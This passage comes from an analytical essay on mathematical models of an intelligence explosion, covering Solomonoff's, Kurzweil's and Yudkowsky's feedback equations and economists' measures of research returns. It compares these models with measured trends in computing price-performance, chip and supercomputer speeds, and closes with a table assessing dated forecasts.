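If W starts at 1, dividing by W^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1:

W^(1 − p) = 1 − (p − 1)t

When p is greater than 1, the right side falls to zero at t = 1/(p − 1). The left side can be zero only if W is infinite, so the singularity occurs at that time.

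| p | W at t = 5 | When W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | never |
| 1 | 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | t = 10 |
| 1.5 | no value | t = 2 |
| 2 | no value | t = 1 |

The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* also includes the result that W becomes infinite in a finite time for every power p above 1. Adding people's steady contribution back changes when this happens, but the threshold is still p = 1. With that contribution, p = 1.1 and no knowledge at the start, W becomes infinite at about t = 10.1.

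The mathematical threshold is exact, but it would be very hard to find in data. At t = 1, the curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by only about 5 per cent, although the p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite nine units of time later and the p = 1 curve never does.

### Researchers who run on the chips

Fourteen years before Moravec's note, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had derived a runaway with p = 2. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines could do the work of computer scientists and anyone could buy more of them. His model has three quantities:

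- c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counting as 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

He connected them with two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

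The first means the same spending buys more artificial researchers as computing becomes cheaper. The second means computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff thought the human community halved the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives Rx = R + A(c² − 1)/2. The community therefore grows as follows:

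dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. Cutting spending by 99 per cent therefore adds only about 17 years, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in those not yet discovered. He claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

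Yudkowsky's 1996 argument assumes that the researchers become faster, not more numerous. Each doubling of computer speed takes two years of their own time, so as they speed up, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last, and the total approaches four years. Hanson returned to this calculation in the debate about Vinge. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post by Papworth (2005), quotes a copy of the essay that gives 2021 as the year when speed becomes infinite. Papworth compared this prediction to an old joke in which the growing number of Elvis impersonators reaches a third of the world's population by 2019.

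The sum assumes that the researchers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If faster chips arrive continuously, speed grows according to dV/dt = (ln 2/2)V² and becomes infinite after 2/(ln 2) years, or about 2.9 years. This is Moravec's computers-only case with time measured in years.

On the Extropians mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The second objection is more damaging, because engineers spend part of a two-year doubling waiting for factories and test results. Suppose that 18 of the 24 months are thinking, which takes half as long after each doubling, and the other six are manufacturing that can't be sped up. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching a limit of six, so growth settles into an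 exponential about four times as fast as at the start. Any fixed delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, though the speed-up may still be enormous.

Another participant on the list, Leitl (1996), rejected the premise that computer power was still doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising, and that chip makers would soon reach the limits of printing circuits with light. He was wrong that computing had already entered its "saturation zone", since by Kurzweil's later figures price-performance kept improving for decades. But his point about memory applies to any argument that uses one measure of speed, because a processor waiting for data gains little from a faster clock.

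### Where Kurzweil's second exponential comes from

Kurzweil's appendix has the same W and V as Moravec's note, but the link between them is weaker. He makes speed proportional to knowledge and the growth of knowledge proportional to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

This is the p = 1 case, in which the design loop produces only exponential growth. Kurzweil calls the proportional link conservative because inventions usually multiply one another's effects. If he had used a multiplying link, as Moravec did at first, his model would have reached infinity.

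To get faster growth he adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting for N and V gives:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

Dividing by W turns the left side into the growth rate of knowledge, d(ln W)/dt. Integrating then gives ln W = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t) plus a constant, which means:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

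This formula is a double exponential. People copying it can easily drop the inner exponential, which makes the claim much weaker. If the exponent contains t² instead, the growth rate rises linearly. That solution is correct if spending rises by the same amount every year, but not if it grows exponentially.

If N is constant instead, the doubling time never changes, however much computers help with the research.

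In the model, spending depends only on time. But Kurzweil writes in the same appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. If so, spending should depend on knowledge. Suppose spending N is proportional to W^q, where W is knowledge. The equation then becomes dW/dt ∝ W^(1 + q), and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time for any q above zero. Kurzweil avoids this result only because his model sets the growth of spending independently of knowledge.

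He derives the double exponential in another way from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had suggested that a network of n users is worth an amount proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the internet doesn't become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. He estimates that its value to each user grows with the logarithm of n, so the whole network is worth n log n. By analogy, he writes:

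dW/dt = W + W ln W

With u = ln W, this becomes du/dt = 1 + u. Starting from W = 1, the solution is u = exp(t) − 1, or W = exp(exp(t) − 1). Kurzweil gives exp(exp(t)), which has the same shape but is too large by a constant factor of e. If Metcalfe's n² replaced n log n, knowledge would grow at a rate of at least W² and become infinite in a finite time. Whether the model predicts infinite knowledge therefore depends on how much value each new user adds to the network.

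The same equation fills part of the gap in Moravec's note by giving a double exponential just above the exponential case. This growth is very rapid but computable.

### How economists measure returns to research

Applying the equations requires a measured value for the returns to research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses Moore's law as its leading example and defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

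In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century. But sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity for chips fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

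Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's models both assume that the growth rate is proportional to research effort, which these figures contradict. Under that assumption, an 18-fold increase in effort should have cut the doubling time for transistors from two years to about six weeks. The number of researchers is only a proxy for Kurzweil's N, which includes all the resources that people devote to computation, but the gap between the predicted and actual doubling times is far too large for this difference to explain.

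The missing term is rising difficulty. One can add it by assuming that research productivity falls as chips improve, in proportion to V^(−b). Since productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent, b is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of the transistor count made researchers about 13 per cent less productive by this measure. For a constant number of researchers, the growth equation is then:

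dV/dt ∝ V × V^(−0.19) = V^0.81

The power is below 1, so growth would have slowed down. Chip design software kept improving throughout this period, and the measured productivity already includes whatever help it gave engineers. The tools didn't keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, so companies hired more engineers to make up the difference.

This doesn't show how much worse the engineers would have done with older tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much it would set back the next generation of chips if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel, but he thought it would be very wrong to expect them to add only as many transistors per year as they did in 1998.

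The result changes completely if the researchers are programs that run on the chips. Assume that their number or speed rises in proportion to V. This adds 1 to the power:

dV/dt ∝ V^1.81

The same data that show ideas getting harder to find would imply a finite-time singularity if the product of the research could do the research itself. The required research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent a year, while the product grew by 35 per cent, so the supply of researchers would grow about five times as fast as the need for them.

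Large teams waste effort, which weakens this result. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *New report*, his announcement of a longer paper, one participant thought that output grows nearly in proportion to team size for up to five people, but falls far short of that for groups of a hundred or more. If doubling the number of researchers raised their combined output by only 40 per cent, the power would be about 1.4 instead of 1.81, which would delay the runaway but not prevent it. Fixed delays are a more serious objection, and so is the assumption that computers do every part of the research. The power rises from 0.81 to 1.81 only if computers replace people rather than just assist them.

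### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

The longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), argues for the same conclusion without the researcher counts. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law unchanged past the date when a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that designing better computers might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it.

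Yudkowsky saw no reason for such a match. He thought of Moore's law as the rate at which engineers with human brains make progress against rising difficulty, so faster engineers should make faster progress. If the difficulty rose steeply enough to stop an explosion, he argued, human engineers would have made slower-than-exponential progress, but their progress was exponential. It would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to design just as AI systems started to design them.

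The argument has a gap, because the number of human engineers was growing. Even if chips had become much harder to improve, companies could have produced the same record by hiring fast enough. But to cancel the advantage of researchers who run on the chips, b would have to be at least 1, and the number of researchers would have had to grow as fast as the number of transistors. Yudkowsky, crediting Carl Shulman, points out that Intel does not have the 343 million employees such growth would imply.

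According to Yudkowsky, growth depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it applies the ability it already has to improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

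He described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of ln(1,000), or 6.908 units, adding these to the work raises the next yield to only 6.915, and later rounds barely raise it further. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that still grows exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI system improves itself so quickly that it outpaces the rest of the economy.

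The reactor also shows why the time between generations matters as much as the return. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because 0.6 per cent of them emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, but delays affect the speed of any feedback loop.

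The best evidence against accelerating growth comes from chess. According to a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post concludes that exponential improvements in AI's inputs may bring only linear improvements in its outputs.

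With chess-like returns, where research ability rises only with the logarithm of computer speed, growth in Moravec's computers-only case would still accelerate, but it would no longer reach infinity in a finite time. If computer speed grows exponentially with knowledge, V = exp(W), the logarithm of speed is W, so dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially and computer speed grows double-exponentially. With the weaker link V = W, the equation is dW/dt = ln W, and growth is slower than exponential. The chess record is evidence about how useful computing is to a thinker, but not about how much each discovery improves computers.

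The chess rating scale also makes progress look slower than it might on another scale. A player with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Yudkowsky lists both the chess result and evidence that points the other way. Humans have about four times the cortex of a chimpanzee, but he thinks they get far more than four times as much from it. He concludes that no single growth law covers all the cases and that researchers should model the causes of each.

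### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the impact of AI, separates three loops that the older models combine. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip-production loop, they help make more chips, which requires more factories and equipment. The chip-technology loop is closest to the design loop of Moravec and Kurzweil.

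The three loops have very different delays. New software can run on existing chips almost at once, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario relies on this difference. In it, an AI system first rewrites its own software or acquires more servers, and turns to new hardware only after it has become much more capable. In chess, better software alone has brought large gains. By Yudkowsky's figures, the program Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue while using a fifth as many operations per second.

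The software loop accelerates if the return to research is above 1, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. The existing chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. With a return below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the earlier equations, a return of r gives p = 2 − 1/r, so a return of 1 gives exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures imply a return of about 5, since transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort.

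The evidence for software is less clear. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms allow for a return below 1, but there is a good chance that it is above 1. The article cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose model also includes the limits that eventually stop the loop. In March 2025, he estimated that the loop would most likely produce about three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly around ten. That would be a large acceleration, but far from the infinite growth in the simple equations.

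Critics of a software explosion reply that AI developers learn which algorithms work by running experiments, which take computing power that the software loop doesn't supply. Suppose that researchers and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the research effort but doubling only the researchers raises it by 41 per cent. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the return has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. Progress would then slow down at a return of 1.5, which would otherwise be enough for a runaway. But better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would move the threshold back towards 1.

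## How fast did computing improve, and did its doubling time keep shrinking?

Kurzweil put a second exponential in his model because he thought the doubling time of computing was shrinking. Other people's measurements show that it did shrink, but in two steps, in the 1940s and the 1980s. On most measures it has lengthened since 2000. Leading AI systems are the exception, with speeds that have doubled about every nine months, mainly because companies spend more on them each year.

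### Two centuries of computing costs

The longest series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007). The economist William Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person using pencil and paper. One unit of computer power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

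No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several into one index. He used addition speed for the earliest machines, a formula that combines speed with memory for those built between about 1945 and 1975, and standard test programs for later ones. Small errors could build up across these links, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times by the index.

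The cost of computing includes the price of the machine, spread over its working life, and the cost of running it. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after 1944, when a statistical test places the break in the trend. The table shows the continuous rate for each period, so dividing 69 by the percentage gives the number of years it takes computation per dollar to double.

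| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computation per dollar was doubling about once a year in the 1990s, much faster than in earlier decades. But the doubling time grew longer for forty years after World War II and then dropped to less than a third of its previous length, rather than shrinking steadily.

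Only the changes of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. The slowdown after 1975 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and Nordhaus couldn't explain it. His sample may be partly responsible. The typical 1980s machine in it had half the memory of the typical 1970s one, which suggests that small computers were replacing large ones in the sample. Such a shift could hide progress for a while and exaggerate it later.

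The trend also depends on how the record is divided into periods. When Nordhaus split the postwar data at 1980, he found a doubling time of a little under two years before then and 13 months after. That looks much like Moravec's acceleration from two years to one, but the same data divided into decades show a long slowdown followed by a jump.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of test. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar rose at 38 per cent a year on one and 24 per cent on the other, equivalent to doubling times of 22 and 35 months. The organisations that ran the tests couldn't tell him why the results differed.

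### A test for faster-than-exponential growth

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether the growth had been exponential. They used six data series that Koh and Magee had compiled in 2006 for *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. The series cover how much information machines can store, transmit and process, in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of them begin in the nineteenth century. Each includes only record-setting machines, so nobody has to decide which ordinary machines are typical.

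Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale. This produces one growth rate for the whole period, so it can't reveal acceleration. Nagy and colleagues used a formula that lets the line bend:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the slope, and λ sets the bend. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a definite date, which is a finite-time singularity. With λ = −0.03, the doubling time would shrink by about two years per century.

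Nagy and colleagues also accounted for the tendency of machines from around the same time to deviate from the trend by similar amounts. Treating every record as independent evidence would have made the results look more certain than they were. Even with this correction, λ was clearly below zero in all six series, and they rejected the hypothesis of a single exponential.

This is good evidence that computing sped up at some time in the past century or so, but much weaker evidence that it kept speeding up. Nagy and colleagues tried two other curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at whatever date fitted best. They scored each curve on its fit to the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the bending curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the bending curve in four, but the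 differences were too small to choose between the curves.

If computing followed two exponential trends, its doubling time changed once and was otherwise constant, so there is no acceleration to extend into the future. The break that Nordhaus places in 1944 fits this model well. Nagy and colleagues were wary of the model because someone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. They also warned that a curve that fits the past may predict the future badly. Their estimated dates for the singularities were too uncertain to be meaningful.

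### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2004, each generation of smaller transistors was also faster and used less power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to:

C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the transistor, V is the voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. If engineers make every dimension 30 per cent smaller, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. C and V also fall by 30 per cent, and f can rise by 40 per cent. Each transistor then uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5), so the new chip has twice as many transistors and a much faster clock but gets no hotter.

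This ended because the voltage couldn't keep falling. A transistor designed for a very low voltage doesn't switch off completely, so it leaks current and wastes power even when idle. If V stays the same, the power per transistor after the next shrink is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 times what it was before. A chip with twice as many transistors would therefore use about twice as much power and overheat.

Keeping the clock at its old speed limits the increase in power use, but twice as many transistors, each using 0.7 times the power, still use 40 per cent more power in total. Designers may then have to leave part of the chip switched off at any moment, a problem known as dark silicon.

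Muehlhauser and Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. In Nordhaus's data, the typical clock speed had been rising by 28 per cent a year, and a Dell computer of late 2005 ran at 3 gigahertz. Another twenty years at that rate would have taken clock speeds past 700 gigahertz. Processors still run at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers have used the additional transistors mostly to add cores to each chip.

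### Ordinary processors since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 using tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. These tests give each processor a speed score and a rate score. The speed score measures how quickly the processor finishes one task, which is close to single-thread performance. The rate score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time, so additional cores raise it.

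Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, soon after Dennard scaling ended. Rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace for another ten years and then slowed too. Overall, performance has risen about a hundredfold since 2000, doubling every three and a half years.

Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance improved less than Moore's law would predict in every period they studied. By Nordhaus's figures, performance had grown 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. The end of Dennard scaling explains part of this reversal.

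Price-performance kept improving quickly for longer than single-thread performance did. Coyle and Hampton matched benchmark scores with processor prices and found that the cost of computing kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, then fell more slowly. The tests mostly cover servers, and many of the prices come from retail websites, so the result may not apply to every kind of computer. But Muehlhauser and Rieber also found that MIPS per dollar kept rising exponentially after clock speeds stalled.

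Transistor counts grew more steadily. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 42 million transistors for Intel's Pentium 4 of November 2000, so the count had doubled about every two years since the company's first processor in 1971. The count kept rising exponentially after 2004 as manufacturers added cores, although Coyle and Hampton cite several studies that found Moore's law slowing as transistors approach physical limits.

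Memory chips give some indication of how the cost of a transistor has changed. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. For 20 years, the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. According to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, the doubling time lengthened to two years after 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well. The cost of SRAM, a faster type of memory that processors use for data they need immediately, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Memory and processors are manufactured differently, so the cost of a transistor in a processor may have followed a different trend.

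Muehlhauser and Rieber also describe a dispute between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who had denied that computing trends were exponential. Kurzweil replied that he had used a quarter-MIPS computer costing several million dollars in 1967 and had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS one for $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, those machines had never existed. But Tuomi objected only to describing the improvement with a constant growth rate, and comparing two machines can show only the average rate.

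### Graphics and AI chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many simple calculations at once, so they can make good use of extra transistors even if their clock speed doesn't increase. Training a neural network consists largely of such calculations, and most training now runs on GPUs and similar chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance that buyers of AI chips got for each dollar grew by an average of 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives this as the current rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, performance per dollar therefore also doubled about every 1.7 years.

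Performance per dollar improved unevenly between 2023 and 2025. It rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI had only 12 quarterly figures, and most of the growth came from this one transition. The plausible range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, but measuring only the second half of the period would give about one year.

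Prices also depend on how much profit the seller makes. Google's TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI values the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay.

### Better chips, shorter numbers and more money

AI supercomputers have improved much faster than the price-performance of their chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Both the number of chips per system and the performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year.

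The leading systems improved faster than chips in general. Pilz and colleagues estimate that performance per chip typically grew by a factor of 1.28 a year for 32-bit calculations and 1.38 for 16-bit ones. They think the leading systems did better because their owners bought the newest chips.

Higher spending contributed more to the growth than the even split between more chips and better chips suggests, because newer chips cost more. The hardware cost of a leading system rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, while performance rose 2.5-fold. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 32 per cent a year (2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32), doubling every two and a half years. On a logarithmic scale, where yearly factors can be added, higher spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth and better value for about 30 per cent.

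Colossus, which xAI was running in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, but it also cost about 35 times as much. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. The comparison is rough, because Pilz and colleagues expect most of their cost estimates to be correct only to within a factor of three, and government laboratories often get discounts.

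All these system figures are for 16-bit numbers, so they leave out a third source of growth, lower precision. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven digits and a 16-bit number to about three. Neural networks can usually work with the lower precision. A chip needs smaller circuits to multiply shorter numbers and can fetch more of them from memory in the same time, so it can do more calculations per second.

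Between 2019 and 2025, AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for training, and partly to 8-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of company-owned systems rose 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits, but about 3.0-fold a year if they counted the fastest format each chip could use. Lower precision therefore added about 11 per cent a year, or nearly a factor of two over six years, which is about what halving the length of the numbers once should give. This source of growth is limited, because a 32-bit number can be halved only five times before it reaches a single bit.

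Price-performance figures differ in how they account for numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out the faster formats. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score, and the yearly gain of 49 per cent excludes such speed-ups.

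Chip sales also suggest that most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to totals calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so on a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase in computing power sold.

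The computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Growth in the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The fastest supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers by how quickly they solve a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. The fastest machine on the first list performed 59.7 billion operations per second. By November 2006, as Nordhaus reports, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 280.6 trillion, which implies a doubling every 13 months. In June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), a previously unlisted Chinese machine took first place with 2.198 billion billion operations per second. That is about 7,800 times as fast as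 Blue Gene/L, which implies that the doubling time since 2006 has been longer, at about 18 months.

Pilz and colleagues cite a much lower growth rate for the fastest machine on the list, 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the list, where the top performance rose 37-millionfold between 1993 and 2026, or about 1.7-fold a year. At 1.45-fold a year, it would have risen about 200,000-fold.

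LineShine uses only conventional processors, not GPUs, and needs about 42.2 megawatts of electricity, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026). At that power, it performs about 52 billion operations per second per watt, fewer than the 65 billion the most efficient supercomputer managed in 2023. A larger machine can therefore set a new speed record even if its chips are no more efficient than older ones.

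The ranking also measures only part of what new machines can do, because its 64-bit test doesn't measure mixed-precision computing, in which a machine uses short numbers except where it needs long ones. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* mentions a growing emphasis on this approach.

### Do official price indexes miss the gains?

Government statistics show computers improving much more slowly than the performance data do. Adjusted for general inflation, the official American price index for computers and related equipment fell by 18.7 per cent a year between 1969 and 2004. Over almost the same period, Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing fell by 50.7 per cent a year. If both measured the same thing, computation per dollar would have doubled every 3.7 years by the official index and every 16 months by Nordhaus's measure.

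Statisticians often adjust computer prices by estimating how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, adds to the price. Nordhaus objected that the government's formulas included no direct measure of a computer's speed. He thought it mattered more that people increasingly buy computers for things other than computing. An $809 Dell computer in late 2005 contained a processor worth $218, and the rest of the price covered drives, ports, software and assembly.

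But by his own calculation, the second reason explains little of the gap. He assumed that computing made up the whole price of a computer in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. Leaving out the other parts would change the yearly fall in price from 45 to 48 per cent, but his figure and the official one differ by 32 percentage points.

Economists disagree about whether innovation has slowed since 2000 or the statistics have failed to capture it fully. Productivity has grown slowly in many countries since the mid-2000s, and some economists blame weaker innovation. Coyle and Hampton think that computing, at least, has made considerable progress that the official figures understate. They cite the economist David Byrne, who estimated in 2022 that statisticians measure about 80 per cent of American electronic equipment production with price indexes backed by little or no research showing that they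 can separate better quality from inflation.

Byrne and his colleagues later built an alternative index for semiconductors from the number of transistors manufacturers produced. Coyle and Hampton report that this index shows a smaller boom in the 1990s than the official figures do, and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s. If the index is right, progress in chips was steadier than the official figures suggest, which would weaken the case for both a marked acceleration in the 1990s and a collapse afterwards.

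An official index can still be useful for its own purpose, since a person who mainly writes letters gains little from a processor that is twice as fast. But performance-based measures are more relevant to computers designing computers, because the amount of computation matters more there than its value to the average buyer.

### From 1997 to 2027

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in computing power over thirty years. Moravec's chart ends in 1997, when he thought computing was doubling every 12 months. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of 2³⁰, or about one billion, between 1997 and 2027. If it doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

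The last column of the table shows what each measured rate would give if it lasted thirty years. Most of the series are much shorter than that, so the column compares the rates rather than recording what happened.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Factor in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 9 months | 870 billion |
| *Doubling every year* | | 12 months | 1.1 billion |
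| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1995–2006 | 14 months | 84 million |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer (TOP500) | 1993–2026 | 16 months | 7.6 million |
| AI-chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 21 months | 160,000 |
| *Doubling every two years* | | 24 months | 33,000 |
| AI-supercomputer performance per dollar (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 30 months | 3,800 |
| Performance of ordinary processors (Coyle and Hampton) | since 2000 | about 42 months | about 400 |

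Of these series, only the speed of AI supercomputers doubles in less than a year. When adjusted for the machines' rising cost, it takes more than two years to double.

Combining two of the rates gives a rough estimate of the growth in price-performance from 1997 to 2027. Nine years at Nordhaus's rate for 1995 to 2006 give a factor of about 240, and 21 years at Epoch AI's rate give about 4,300. The combined factor is about one million, equivalent to a steady doubling every 18 months. This estimate assumes that the recent rate for AI chips also held from 2006 onwards, and it leaves out the one-off gain from moving suitable work from ordinary processors to GPUs. Kurzweil's newer doubling time of about 16 months would give a factor of roughly six million over the same period. A doubling time that stayed at one year after 1997 would give a factor of a billion by 2027, about 170 to 1,000 times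 as high as these estimates, and one that kept shrinking would give even more.

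## Which of the dated predictions came true?

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up fairly well, and Kurzweil's were several years too early, but both men wrongly expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. All of Good's dates for an intelligent machine passed without one. Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence could still come true, since the period he gave runs until the end of 2030.

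The table lists the forecasts that have come due and three that haven't yet.

| Forecast | Claim | Due | Outcome | How clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hardware* | | | | |
| Good, 1959 | Electronic parts a million times as fast as neurons | 1969 | Roughly true | Fairly |
| Good, 1965 | Large computers run at a billion pulses per second | 1980 | About 20 years late | Very |
| Moravec, late 1970s | A supercomputer matches the brain, given enough effort | Late 1990s | True in 1996, if he still meant a trillion operations per second | Fairly |
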